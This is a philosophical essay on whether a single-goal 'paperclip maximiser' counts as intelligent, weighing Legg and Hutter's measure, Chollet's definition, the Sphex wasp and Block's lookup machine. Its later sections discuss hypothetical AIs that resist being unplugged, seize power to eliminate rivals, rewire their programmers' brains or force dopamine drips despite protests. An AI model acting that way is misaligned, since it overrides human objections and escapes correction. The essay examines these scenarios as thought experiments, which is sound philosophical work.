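| Agent | Reward in environment 1 (weight 1/2) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 1/4) | Reward in environment 3 (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
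| Rock-like policy, which always does the same thing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reward seeker | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7375 |
| Paperclip maximiser, indifferent to the reward | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2125 |
| Paperclip maximiser, when the reward comes in paperclips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7375 |

The rock-like policy scores 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.125, because some environments give a small reward to an agent that does nothing. The indifferent maximiser scores slightly higher because it moves around looking for wire and sometimes gets a reward by accident. The last row assumes that the maximiser performs exactly as the reward seeker does when the reward is something it pursues.

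The rock gets a score of 0.125, but people who say that a rock isn't intelligent don't mean that it has a small amount of intelligence. Legg and Hutter want a continuous scale so that they can compare learning algorithms, including very simple ones. They put an agent that acts at random near the bottom, and above it an agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is at the top. Deep Blue comes below the agent with the table, because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. Part of the aim is to track progress towards generally intelligent machines. Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that researchers can't do this reliably without a more precise definition of intelligence.

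The formula gives a scale for comparing agents, but it doesn't draw a line between the intelligent and the unintelligent. It therefore can't confirm or refute the refuser's claim that the maximiser falls outside the concept of intelligence altogether. Anyone who wants such a line has to choose a cut-off, and will presumably choose one that fits what they already think about the maximiser.

### Incompetent or just uninterested?

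The two rows for the paperclip maximiser are more troublesome. Its abilities are the same in both, and only the rewards in the test differ. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the reward it collects, so an agent that could collect nearly all of the reward but pursues paperclips instead scores about the same as an incompetent one.

Psychologists who test animals have a similar problem. They cannot explain to a rat what a maze is for, so they put food at the end, and a clever rat that has just eaten may do badly. Legg and Hutter knew this work and adopted its use of rewards. They considered building a goal into each agent instead, but they wanted agents that an examiner could set to any task, so they chose not to design for agents with a single fixed goal, such as a paperclip maximiser.

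Their mathematics defines an agent only by its policy, a rule that turns histories into actions. The policy doesn't separately specify what the agent wants, so the formula can't distinguish lack of ability from lack of interest.

A sufficiently capable system therefore doesn't automatically count as highly intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition. But this gives the refuser little support. A machine that cared only about curing malaria would score just as low if the reward did nothing for malaria. And rewarding the maximiser with paperclips raises its score from 0.2125 to 0.7375, although its goal is as pointless as before.

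The reward seeker is single-minded too, since its only goal is reward. Legg and Hutter admit that "in a sense its goal is fixed", but reply that this isn't very limiting, because the reward can depend on winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. AIXI, which has the highest score of any agent, has the same fixed goal. So having one fixed final goal doesn't lower an agent's score on this measure, provided that it is the goal being scored.

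A paperclip maximiser will pursue other rewards when they help it make paperclips. If the reward is money, and money buys steel, it will pursue the reward as hard as any other agent would. It does badly only when the reward doesn't help it make paperclips, even indirectly.

### Zero for the rock and the maximiser

Writers on the measure have noticed parts of this problem. Legg and Hutter give the random agent the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that an agent that aims to minimise reward gets the lowest score, although scoring that low is as hard as scoring high.

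Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish an agent as well as reward it. Every environment then has a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. They show how to measure complexity so that an environment and its mirror image always have the same weight.

It follows that if an agent has a twin that mistakes punishments for rewards and pursues them with the same ingenuity, the twin's score is exactly the negative of the original's. An agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards at all scores exactly 0, because it loses in the mirror image of each environment whatever it earns by luck in the original.

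In the invented example, the indifferent maximiser's 0.3 in the first environment would now come with −0.3 in that environment's mirror image, and likewise for the other two environments. Its total is therefore 0, the same as the rock-like policy's. This version of the measure has the natural zero point that the original lacked, and it puts the rock there, as ordinary speakers would. But it also puts the paperclip maximiser there, at least if the maximiser ignores the rewards completely and doesn't even use them as clues about where the wire is.

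Alexander and Hutter expect readers to object to negative intelligence scores, but think they make perfect sense once environments can punish agents. They also consider the case for giving low scorers the benefit of the doubt. Someone who answers every question wrong in a true-false test must know the right answers, and might have meant to get them wrong. One could therefore use the absolute value of the score, which they say would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis more closely. Alexander and Hutter don't choose between the two versions, which they regard as equally valid measures, one of performance and one of the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme. They also warn that measuring intelligence by average performance may conflict with some everyday uses of "intelligent".

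The repair proposed in the literature is to ignore the sign of an agent's score. This works for agents that want the opposite of the reward, but it doesn't help the paperclip maximiser, whose goal has nothing to do with the reward and whose score is 0 either way.

An alternative is to score each agent by its own goals, so that the paperclip maximiser is scored on making paperclips. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the measure isn't built that way because it would favour agents that simply assign high values to things. An agent that gave every possible state of the world the highest value would get full marks for doing nothing. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" that rewards the agent according to the state of the world, but for simplicity they have the environment give the rewards.

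Perhaps one could score the maximiser by comparing the number of paperclips it makes with the most that any agent could have made in its place. An agent that is pleased with everything would gain no marks if the examiner gave them only for outcomes that were hard to bring about. But the examiner would first have to know each agent's goal. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong suggests that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it always ends up making ice cream, ice cream is among its goals. He calls this definition somewhat informal, and a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts seems to satisfy it.

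One might also deny that intelligence requires a goal. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it debatable whether goals are a requirement. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That reply is too hasty for the maximiser, because anyone can observe its intelligence by looking at the factories instead of the reward.

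### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) does too. A change of language alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for many purposes but can greatly change agents' scores. Leike and Hutter prove that, with an unlucky choice of language, AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that for any policy a computer could follow, some language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

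Hibbard had proved something similar. For any single environment, there is a language in which every agent's score is almost exactly half its total reward in that environment. Suppose the environment gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that never moves and less to any other. The agent that never moves then scores about 0.5. A reward seeker that moves for a while before learning to stay still, and so receives only 0.6, scores about 0.3.

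That language would be a perverse choice, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between *simple* languages would make little difference to highly intelligent machines. They also admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right language. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter still saw no answer in sight. But Alexander and Hutter suggest that the choice could be useful. For example, a language in which chess is very easy to describe would give a measure of chess intelligence, on which Deep Blue would presumably do well.

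The paperclip maximiser's scores depend on what the examiner rewards and on the examiner's programming language, neither of which has anything to do with whether paperclips are worth making.

### Learning new skills

Other definitions are based on how an agent acquires its abilities. Legg and Hutter quote an early example from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes, so the answer depends on which of these we mean by intelligence.

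The most influential recent version comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Skill is only the output of this process, so a system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and hardly intelligent at all. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as the ratio of the speed of learning to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed.

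Chollet's definition separates cases that Legg and Hutter deliberately treat alike. They consider a machine that only looks up its answers in an impossibly large table, and say that they "simply do not care" how it works, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. On Chollet's definition the table would have no intelligence, because it has learnt nothing and all its skill comes from whoever filled it in. Many ordinary speakers would probably agree with Chollet.

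A rock acquires no skills, so it has no intelligence by this definition. The reward seeker's score of 0.7375 doesn't tell us how intelligent it is, because we would need to know whether it worked out the three environments in a few tries or had the solutions from the start. Similarly, two paperclip maximisers could run identical factories but differ in how they came to know metallurgy. One that began with little knowledge and taught itself from a handful of experiments is very intelligent. If the builders supplied the metallurgy, we can only say so far that the machine is skilled.

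The problem of motivation recurs in testing. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are sets of unfamiliar puzzles, which he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. A paperclip maximiser might leave every answer blank if it didn't expect solving them to lead to more paperclips. Whether this would count against its intelligence depends on whether we read "efficiency at acquiring skills" as a capacity or as a record of what the machine has actually learnt. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker says he had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and not a process. The maximiser still has the capacity even if it leaves the answers blank. If we go by the record instead, the blank answers count against it, but the record would also include most sciences, because most of them help with making paperclips.

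The other speaker in the dialogue agrees that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. That seems right, and it means that Chollet's definition, like Bostrom's, can't show that an ordinary speaker is wrong to think intelligence also requires something else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of human-level machine intelligence, raises the narrower worry that the benchmark may end up measuring a knack for one class of abstract puzzle.

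The same paper observes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A paperclip maximiser that gave up paperclips for medicine would not count as more intelligent unless it also learned faster.

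## Does a fixed goal make a system less intelligent?

People often call something unintelligent because it is rigid. An intelligent creature notices when a method has stopped working and tries another. A paperclip maximiser never gives up its final goal, so it may seem rigid in the way that rules out intelligence.

A system can be rigid in its behaviour, its domain or its final goal. A system with fixed behaviour does the same thing whatever the result, and one with a fixed domain can handle only one sort of problem. A system with a fixed final goal may still vary its methods and take on any problem that comes up. The familiar examples of unintelligent rigidity involve fixed behaviour or a fixed domain, whereas the paperclip maximiser is rigid only in its goal.

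### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known example of fixed behaviour is a story about a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The engineer Wooldridge told it in 1963, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the story, this happened forty times in a row. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

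The story is misleading about wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to an experiment that the naturalist Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre tested one wasp forty times and it never dragged the cricket straight in, but wasps of the same species in another colony did so after two or three rounds. The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later found a wasp that did so on the fifth round. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

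In the most careful test Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved each of 31 wasps' prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The routine is also less pointless than it looks. Brockmann thought it stops prey from getting stuck in the burrow, and Walter Teschner found that some related wasps use the trip inside to turn round. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina objects to dividing organisms into intelligent ones and rigid, mechanical ones, because innate tendencies and simple learning support flexible behaviour in complex ways.

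Even so, the story shows how people use the word "intelligent". Those who believe it conclude that the wasp isn't intelligent. They object that she repeats a step that no longer does any good, not that she wants to feed her young or will want the same thing tomorrow.

Another of Teschner's wasps had her burrow on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round at the entrance. On the seventh attempt she dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs as she turned, and pulled it in. Keijzer calls this an "anti-Sphex story". The wasp seems intelligent because she changed her method, even though her goal stayed the same. The paperclip maximiser would likewise find another supplier or another metal if its supplier ran out of steel.

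Dennett used the story of the wasp to ask whether people might be sphexish too, in some less obvious way. The maximiser might also be sphexish at a higher level, returning to paperclips as mindlessly as the wasp returns to her burrow. But the wasp's repetition is a mistake because it prevents her from getting the cricket inside, while making paperclips doesn't interfere with any goal the maximiser has. To call its persistence a mistake, we would need some standard other than its own goal, such as a duty to revise one's goals on reflection.

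### The chess program

Deep Blue wasn't sphexish, since its moves depended on Kasparov's. People who deny that it was intelligent usually point out that it could only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example that even the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. This objection doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which could find city hall and would go there if it needed a permit for its factory.

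The wasp and the chess program are confusing examples because they also have fixed goals, if we credit them with goals at all. The table compares them with the maximiser and with an imaginary machine that throws dice every morning to choose one of a hundred goals, then plays back a routine its builders recorded for that goal.

| System | Fixed behaviour? | Fixed domain? | Fixed final goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
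| The wasp in the story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chess program | No | Yes | Yes |
| The paperclip maximiser | No | No | Yes |
| The dice machine | Yes | No | No |

Nobody would call the dice machine intelligent just because its goals change. So having goals that change isn't enough for intelligence, though it might still be necessary. We can't use the wasp and the chess program to show that it is necessary, because we have other reasons for denying that they are intelligent.

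### A machine with every answer

Flexible behaviour may not be enough for intelligence either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that would pass any one-hour Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers list all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say.

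When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It could chat about anything as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

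Block compares the machine with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems a genius until we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes behind it. He thinks this is already part of the ordinary concept, and our reaction to Jones suggests that Block is right.

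A paperclip maximiser that looked up every action in such a table would be no more intelligent than the conversation machine. But the same would be true of a malaria-curing machine that used a table, so this objection doesn't depend on the machine's goal. The paperclip maximiser people usually imagine learns physics and designs factories that its programmers never thought of. Block rejects the objection that his argument would make any machine's intelligence merely that of its programmers. He says that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents did most of the work of producing it. If he is right, Bruiger was wrong to say that a tool has only the intelligence of its designer or user.

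The maximiser's programmers may have chosen its goal, but that doesn't make its plans theirs. When a city asks an engineer for a bridge, the design shows the engineer's intelligence, not the city's. Jones's case is different because he copied the moves we admired him for.

Block also distinguishes the capacity to respond sensibly from the tendency to do so, because an intelligent system might believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. The distinction fits the maximiser that leaves a puzzle blank because solving it won't produce any paperclips. Block admits he can't say much about what the lookup machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing, which may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. We can see that the lookup machine is unintelligent without knowing whether it values anything, so the example doesn't show that this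 richness must include a rich set of values.

### Four signs of intelligent behaviour

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, sets the lookup machine aside because the laws of nature rule it out. A calculation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* supports this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different 500-word answers, so a list of even a minute fraction of them wouldn't fit in the universe. Coelho Mollo also doubts that intuitions about such outlandish cases should carry much weight. If he is right, we should also be wary of intuitions that paperclip maximisers are, or are not, intelligent.

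His own account is about behaviour alone, so that it can apply equally to people, animals and machines. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate in the light of goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or changing appropriately in the light of its past dealings with the world.

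The paperclip maximiser seems to meet all four conditions. It can run a mine or conduct a negotiation, it changes its plans when a supplier goes bankrupt, nearly everything it does serves its goal, and it learns from failed experiments. Coelho Mollo says that a system that can only recognise objects in pictures is not general enough, but that system is limited by its fixed domain rather than by a fixed goal.

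The wording of the third condition matters, however. When he surveys other people's definitions, he describes goal-directedness as "forming and pursuing goals appropriate to the circumstances". On that wording, one could object that making paperclips is not an appropriate goal when hospitals need the steel. His own version requires only that the behaviour suit the system's goals. It omits the requirement that the goals suit the circumstances, which someone who denies that such a system is intelligent would most want to keep.

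Coelho Mollo's other conditions also contain the word "appropriate", but he doesn't say by what standard. If the standard is the system's own goals, the maximiser passes. If it is what other people would approve of, the maximiser fails once it does something harmful, but the intelligent fraudster would fail too. Coelho Mollo wants a notion that is useful to scientists and is willing to override intuitions to get one. His conditions show that one careful account of flexibility allows a fixed goal, but they don't settle what ordinary speakers mean.

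### Strange intelligence

Some people may still feel that an agent so capable and so single-minded is too lopsided to be intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses another kind of lopsidedness, in which a system surpasses humans at some tasks but makes mistakes at others that hardly any human would make. An image classifier might identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. The paper calls this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as we do.

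The paper argues that a glaring mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. There are countless possible goals and environments, and any way of combining a system's successes and failures into one score would be arbitrary. Optical illusions fool humans, and we can't sense electrical fields in water, but we don't conclude that we lack general intelligence. Likewise, one impressive result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that a machine has broad ability.

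This argument concerns tasks that a system fails at, so applying it to the maximiser is a stretch, because the maximiser isn't trying and failing to care about music. If its indifference to everything but paperclips does count as a blind spot, it is only one gap in a vast range of abilities, and on this view it wouldn't disqualify the machine. The argument better fits a less idealised machine that has learned only what its goal has required so far. Such a machine might negotiate brilliantly with steel suppliers but fail to understand a birthday party. We could then describe what it can and can't do without having to decide whether it is "really" intelligent.

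The paper also warns that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we fail to appreciate what it is doing, which is a good reason to distrust a quick refusal to call a system intelligent. But the paper recommends a way to think about intelligence, and ordinary speakers may think differently. If Sternberg is right that they compare candidates with a prototype, and the prototype is a human being, they might count strangeness itself against a machine. They would then also have to count it against the image classifier and a clever octopus, though.

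### Does a mind need many values to become intelligent?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* questions whether a mind that cared about only one thing could have the broad abilities attributed to the maximiser. Its argument starts from the problem of deciding what to pay attention to, a form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 lines of play to examine, more than the number of particles in the universe. Everyday life offers even more possibilities, so any creature that has to act in time must ignore almost all of them.

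On this account, a creature's values determine what it can ignore. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill, and the crack of a twig can make the animal flee instead of approach. The paper calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting bad choices before they kill the animal. Animals have many of these mechanisms, which often conflict, and the conflict helps the animals adapt. The paper argues that large language models acquire a similar filter by absorbing human values from text. A machine that valued only paperclips would have no such filter, so it would have to consider every possible obstacle to production, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish checking them all.

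The paper is surely right that an intelligent system needs some way to tell what is relevant. But it defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for ranking options, and these needn't be final goals. A paperclip maximiser could learn to avoid rust and late deliveries because both mean fewer paperclips. Deep Blue's engineers built it only to win, yet it beat Kasparov without examining 4 × 10^88 lines of play. The paper rightly points out that rules of thumb for chess don't carry over to other problems. But whether a machine could learn good rules for many domains while pursuing a single goal is a question about engineering and learning.

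The taste for sweetness evolved because it guided animals to calories, but people now enjoy sweet things for their own sake. A machine that learned thousands of local preferences might likewise come to value some of the things it preferred in themselves, and then it would no longer be single-minded. This would be a reason to expect few single-minded optimisers, but not to deny that any that existed were intelligent. Rich values might be necessary for becoming intelligent without being part of what intelligence is. In the same way, a child may need affection to learn to talk, but an adult who stopped caring about anyone could still talk.

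The paper also makes the stronger claims that "intelligence cannot exist without some in-built valuation mechanism" and that forcing a language model to pursue a single goal would make it less creative, less adaptive and therefore less intelligent. Its reason for the second claim is that the model would find worse solutions, "even towards achieving its overarching objective". But this judges the system's intelligence by how well it reaches its goals, including the single goal its developers imposed. By that standard, a maximiser that found excellent ways to make paperclips would be intelligent.

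### Would a simple goal survive?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that simple goals would lose out even if a capable machine started with one. A paperclip maximiser would have to preserve its notion of a paperclip, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, each of these is a disadvantage, and a system with all three would tend to lose.

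The essay also draws on human history. An urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The essay argues that if intelligence has changed human goals so much, there is little reason to expect a far more intelligent machine to keep a tiny, literal goal.

On the survival of simple goals, the essay takes most seriously the objection that a machine with such a goal might need to win only once. It could gain enough power to eliminate its competitors before the disadvantages of that goal took effect. The essay replies that staying in control of everything would remain extremely hard and would still require intelligence. That seems true, but the machine could use its intelligence to stay in control for the sake of paperclips.

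In the discussion below the essay, one reader points out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their environments well, and suggests that swarms of simple, quickly changing agents might defeat a few very clever ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

Survival is a poor guide to intelligence. Ants have flourished even though individual ants have little intelligence, and nobody concludes from the Neanderthals' extinction that they had none. Paperclip maximisers could likewise be intelligent even if they lost every contest with more adaptable rivals.

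The essay lists evidence that would change its conclusion, but this evidence is also about survival. For example, it would matter whether models keep their literal training targets as they become more capable, and whether agents with narrow targets beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments. Researchers could answer both questions without learning anything about what speakers mean by "intelligent".

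The essay's wording is more relevant to the concept, since it calls the maximiser's goal "dumb" but allows that the maximiser itself could be a genius. It also predicts that the winners will be systems devoted to becoming more intelligent. A system whose only final goal was to become more intelligent would have a fixed goal, just as the paperclip maximiser does. It would be very odd to say that this goal made it unintelligent.

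## Would an intelligent machine do what was meant?

A capable machine can also seem stupid because it takes a request too literally. Suppose a factory owner asks a powerful AI for more paperclips, and it starts taking the world apart for raw materials. Even a child would know that the owner didn't want that. It is natural to conclude that the machine has too little common sense to be intelligent.

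According to this objection, the machine would be unable to work out what people mean. We can ask whether that is true, so the objection is easier to assess than a bare refusal to call the machine intelligent.

### A debate about a simple request

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised the objection against Stuart Russell in a podcast debate in February 2021. The motion was that trying to build true AI is among the major threats to humanity's survival today, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre. Russell argued for the motion. The Computing Community Consortium, an American group whose council included Mitchell, reports that he compared a machine with one fixed objective to King Midas, who turned his food and his family into gold.

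Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. In Mitchell's view, a general-purpose AI that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that writing down everything we care about as a single objective is very hard. Both claims may be true, but neither rebuts Mitchell's point about what deserves to be called intelligent.

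Mitchell had already made a similar point in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). One of Russell's examples is a climate-control system assigned to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, which decides to do it by getting rid of everybody. Mitchell complains that such a machine is supposed to be far better than any human at "general wisdom and social skills", which Bostrom included in his definition of superintelligence, and yet to have no humanlike common sense.

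This is a fair criticism of that definition. A machine with superb social skills would at least know that people object to being killed, but it could still kill them, since social skills can be used against people, as confidence tricksters use them. It is harder to credit such a machine with "general wisdom", because wisdom in the ordinary sense usually includes some judgement about what to use one's skills for. Bostrom's narrower, instrumental definition of intelligence doesn't have this problem.

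### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014) gives a fuller version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an all-powerful computer told by its programmers to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. If a person seriously proposed this, we would doubt their sanity. Loosemore finds it odd that anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

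His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The machine is intelligent enough to outwit everyone who tries to stop it.
2. It reasons from its instruction to the conclusion that it should put everyone on a drip.
3. People object violently, and the programmers tell the machine that this isn't what they meant. Their protests are strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
4. An intelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when it runs out of time or memory.
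5. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
6. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate such a contradiction.

Loosemore expects that a machine of this kind would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account. Defenders of these scenarios often accuse their critics of assuming that a machine must think like a human or share human values. He replies that he assumes neither and only holds the machine to ordinary standards of consistency. He also objects to using Legg and Hutter's definition to classify such a machine as intelligent, because that replaces the word's common meaning instead of clarifying it. He is right that a definition can't settle what the common meaning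 is, but his own argument depends on the contradiction being real.

The argument is weak where it claims that the protests show the machine has reasoned badly, because that depends on what the machine was reasoning about. If it was trying to work out what the programmers meant by "happy", their protests are excellent evidence that it got the answer wrong. But if its programming simply makes it pursue high levels of dopamine in human brains, the protests give it no reason to doubt that a drip will raise those levels. It could admit that it is fallible, recheck its calculations, consult a pharmacologist, and still go ahead with the drips.

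Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can fail, and that a design error which sets it against their intentions is a perfect example. But a design error of that kind is different from an error in reasoning. If a driver enters the wrong Newport into a satnav, the satnav may plan a good route there, and the mistake is the driver's. Loosemore says that the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies "I don't care". He means this to sound absurd, but the reply is not contradictory.

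### Smiling faces

Loosemore also discusses an exchange between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and building a powerful AI that pursued whatever the network recognised. He feared the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

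However, the AI might be able to tell them apart. If someone asked it which of the two had a pulse, it would answer correctly. But the network that ranks outcomes for it gives both the same score. Similarly, people enjoy the sweetness of diet cola even though they know it contains no sugar.

One remedy would be to add what Loosemore calls checking code, which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky worries that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides everything else, and says designers could easily give it a low priority.

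This is a good reply to the claim that every such machine must go wrong. A machine that must get permission before each action would break that rule by rewiring people to get it, because the rewiring is itself an action that needs permission. But the remedy works because the designers gave the programmers' wishes a certain place among the machine's priorities. It doesn't show that a machine without that priority would be less intelligent.

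Elsewhere, Loosemore has denied arguing that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He objects that people imagine a machine that behaves absurdly about happiness but brilliantly about everything else, including outwitting anyone who tries to unplug it. This would be strange if the absurd behaviour came from poor understanding, because a machine that couldn't grasp what people meant by "happy" would probably misunderstand its opponents too, but not if the machine understands everyone equally well and just has a different goal.

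### The foreman

Stuart Armstrong makes this reply in *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*. He imagines owning a paperclip factory and casually telling his foreman to improve efficiency while he is away. The foreman plans to take over the country, devote its whole economy to paperclips and invade the neighbours for their iron mines. Armstrong would conclude that the foreman was an idiot who had no idea what Armstrong meant. He would also consider him no threat, since anyone who misunderstood an order so badly would be unlikely to gain power.

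Armstrong says that if a superintelligent AI responded to the same request with the same plan, we couldn't draw either conclusion. The AI probably knows exactly what he meant but "just doesn't care", because it follows its programming rather than its knowledge of what the programming was for.

If an ordinary foreman plans an invasion, a gross misunderstanding is one of the few plausible explanations, because he wants to keep his job and doesn't want the country to be at war. We can't assume that a machine has any of these ordinary wishes, so its behaviour could more easily have another explanation. Even with people, we don't always infer stupidity from a failure to do what someone meant. If we tell a builder to use decent timber and he uses the cheapest he can find, we don't usually suspect him of misunderstanding "decent".

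The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to Armstrong's position while defending the opposite one. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he dismisses stories about paperclips and dopamine drips because they require a brilliant AI to make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says that the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence. But earlier in the essay he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If both claims are right, a very intelligent machine would know what we meant but might not have the goal of doing it.

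### Asking for chocolate

Someone who commented on Armstrong's post used the example of asking an AI to get some chocolate. The speaker means that it should do so without spending a fortune, killing anyone or breaking the law, and perhaps that it should mention the diet. Three bad assistants could each fail to do what the speaker meant:

- One brings back a tin of brown paint, because it doesn't understand the instruction.
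- Another robs a sweet shop and is baffled when the speaker is upset. It understood the words but had no idea what the speaker wanted.
- Another robs the shop after correctly predicting how upset the speaker would be. It knew what the speaker wanted, but this had no influence on what it did.

Mitchell's objection succeeds against the assistant with the paint and the one with the baffled expression, since both lack an ability that intelligent people have, but not against the one that predicted everything. If that assistant is unintelligent, it must be because it doesn't care about the right things, and whether such caring is part of intelligence is a separate question.

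A person can understand what someone else wants without feeling any pull to provide it. People who hang up on a telephone salesman, for example, know that he wants them to buy something but feel no pull to buy it.

The paperclip maximiser resembles the assistant that predicted everything. It needs to know what people mean to bargain with suppliers, and it would get much less steel if it couldn't tell that "we'll think about it" meant no. So if common sense is the ability to understand people and foresee what they would object to, the maximiser has plenty of it.

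Armstrong's critics asked why a machine couldn't use this understanding. One suggested that it could build a model of its owner's psychology, test each plan against the model, and stop to ask whenever the model rejected a plan. Armstrong answered that a human lawyer could satisfy the letter of such a rule and still produce a result quite different from what its author wanted. This argument is about how hard it would be to build an obedient machine, and both sides can accept that the machine might understand its owner perfectly.

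### When doing the wrong thing is a mistake

The objection is much stronger against a machine whose goal is to do what people mean. Mitchell describes a simple precursor of such a machine in her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. She learned to program on a computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When something she typed produced an error, she could type DWIM and the computer would guess what she had intended, surprisingly often correctly. Since the command's only purpose was to do what she meant, a wrong guess was a failure at that purpose.

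Suppose a superhuman version of DWIM runs a household, and its final goal is to carry out requests as the people who make them intend. If someone asks it for chocolate and it burns up all the energy in the universe, it has failed at its own goal, and it should have foreseen that. Even under Bostrom's instrumental definition, this failure would be evidence against its intelligence. Mitchell is right about this machine, and people naturally think of a machine like this when a story begins with a request.

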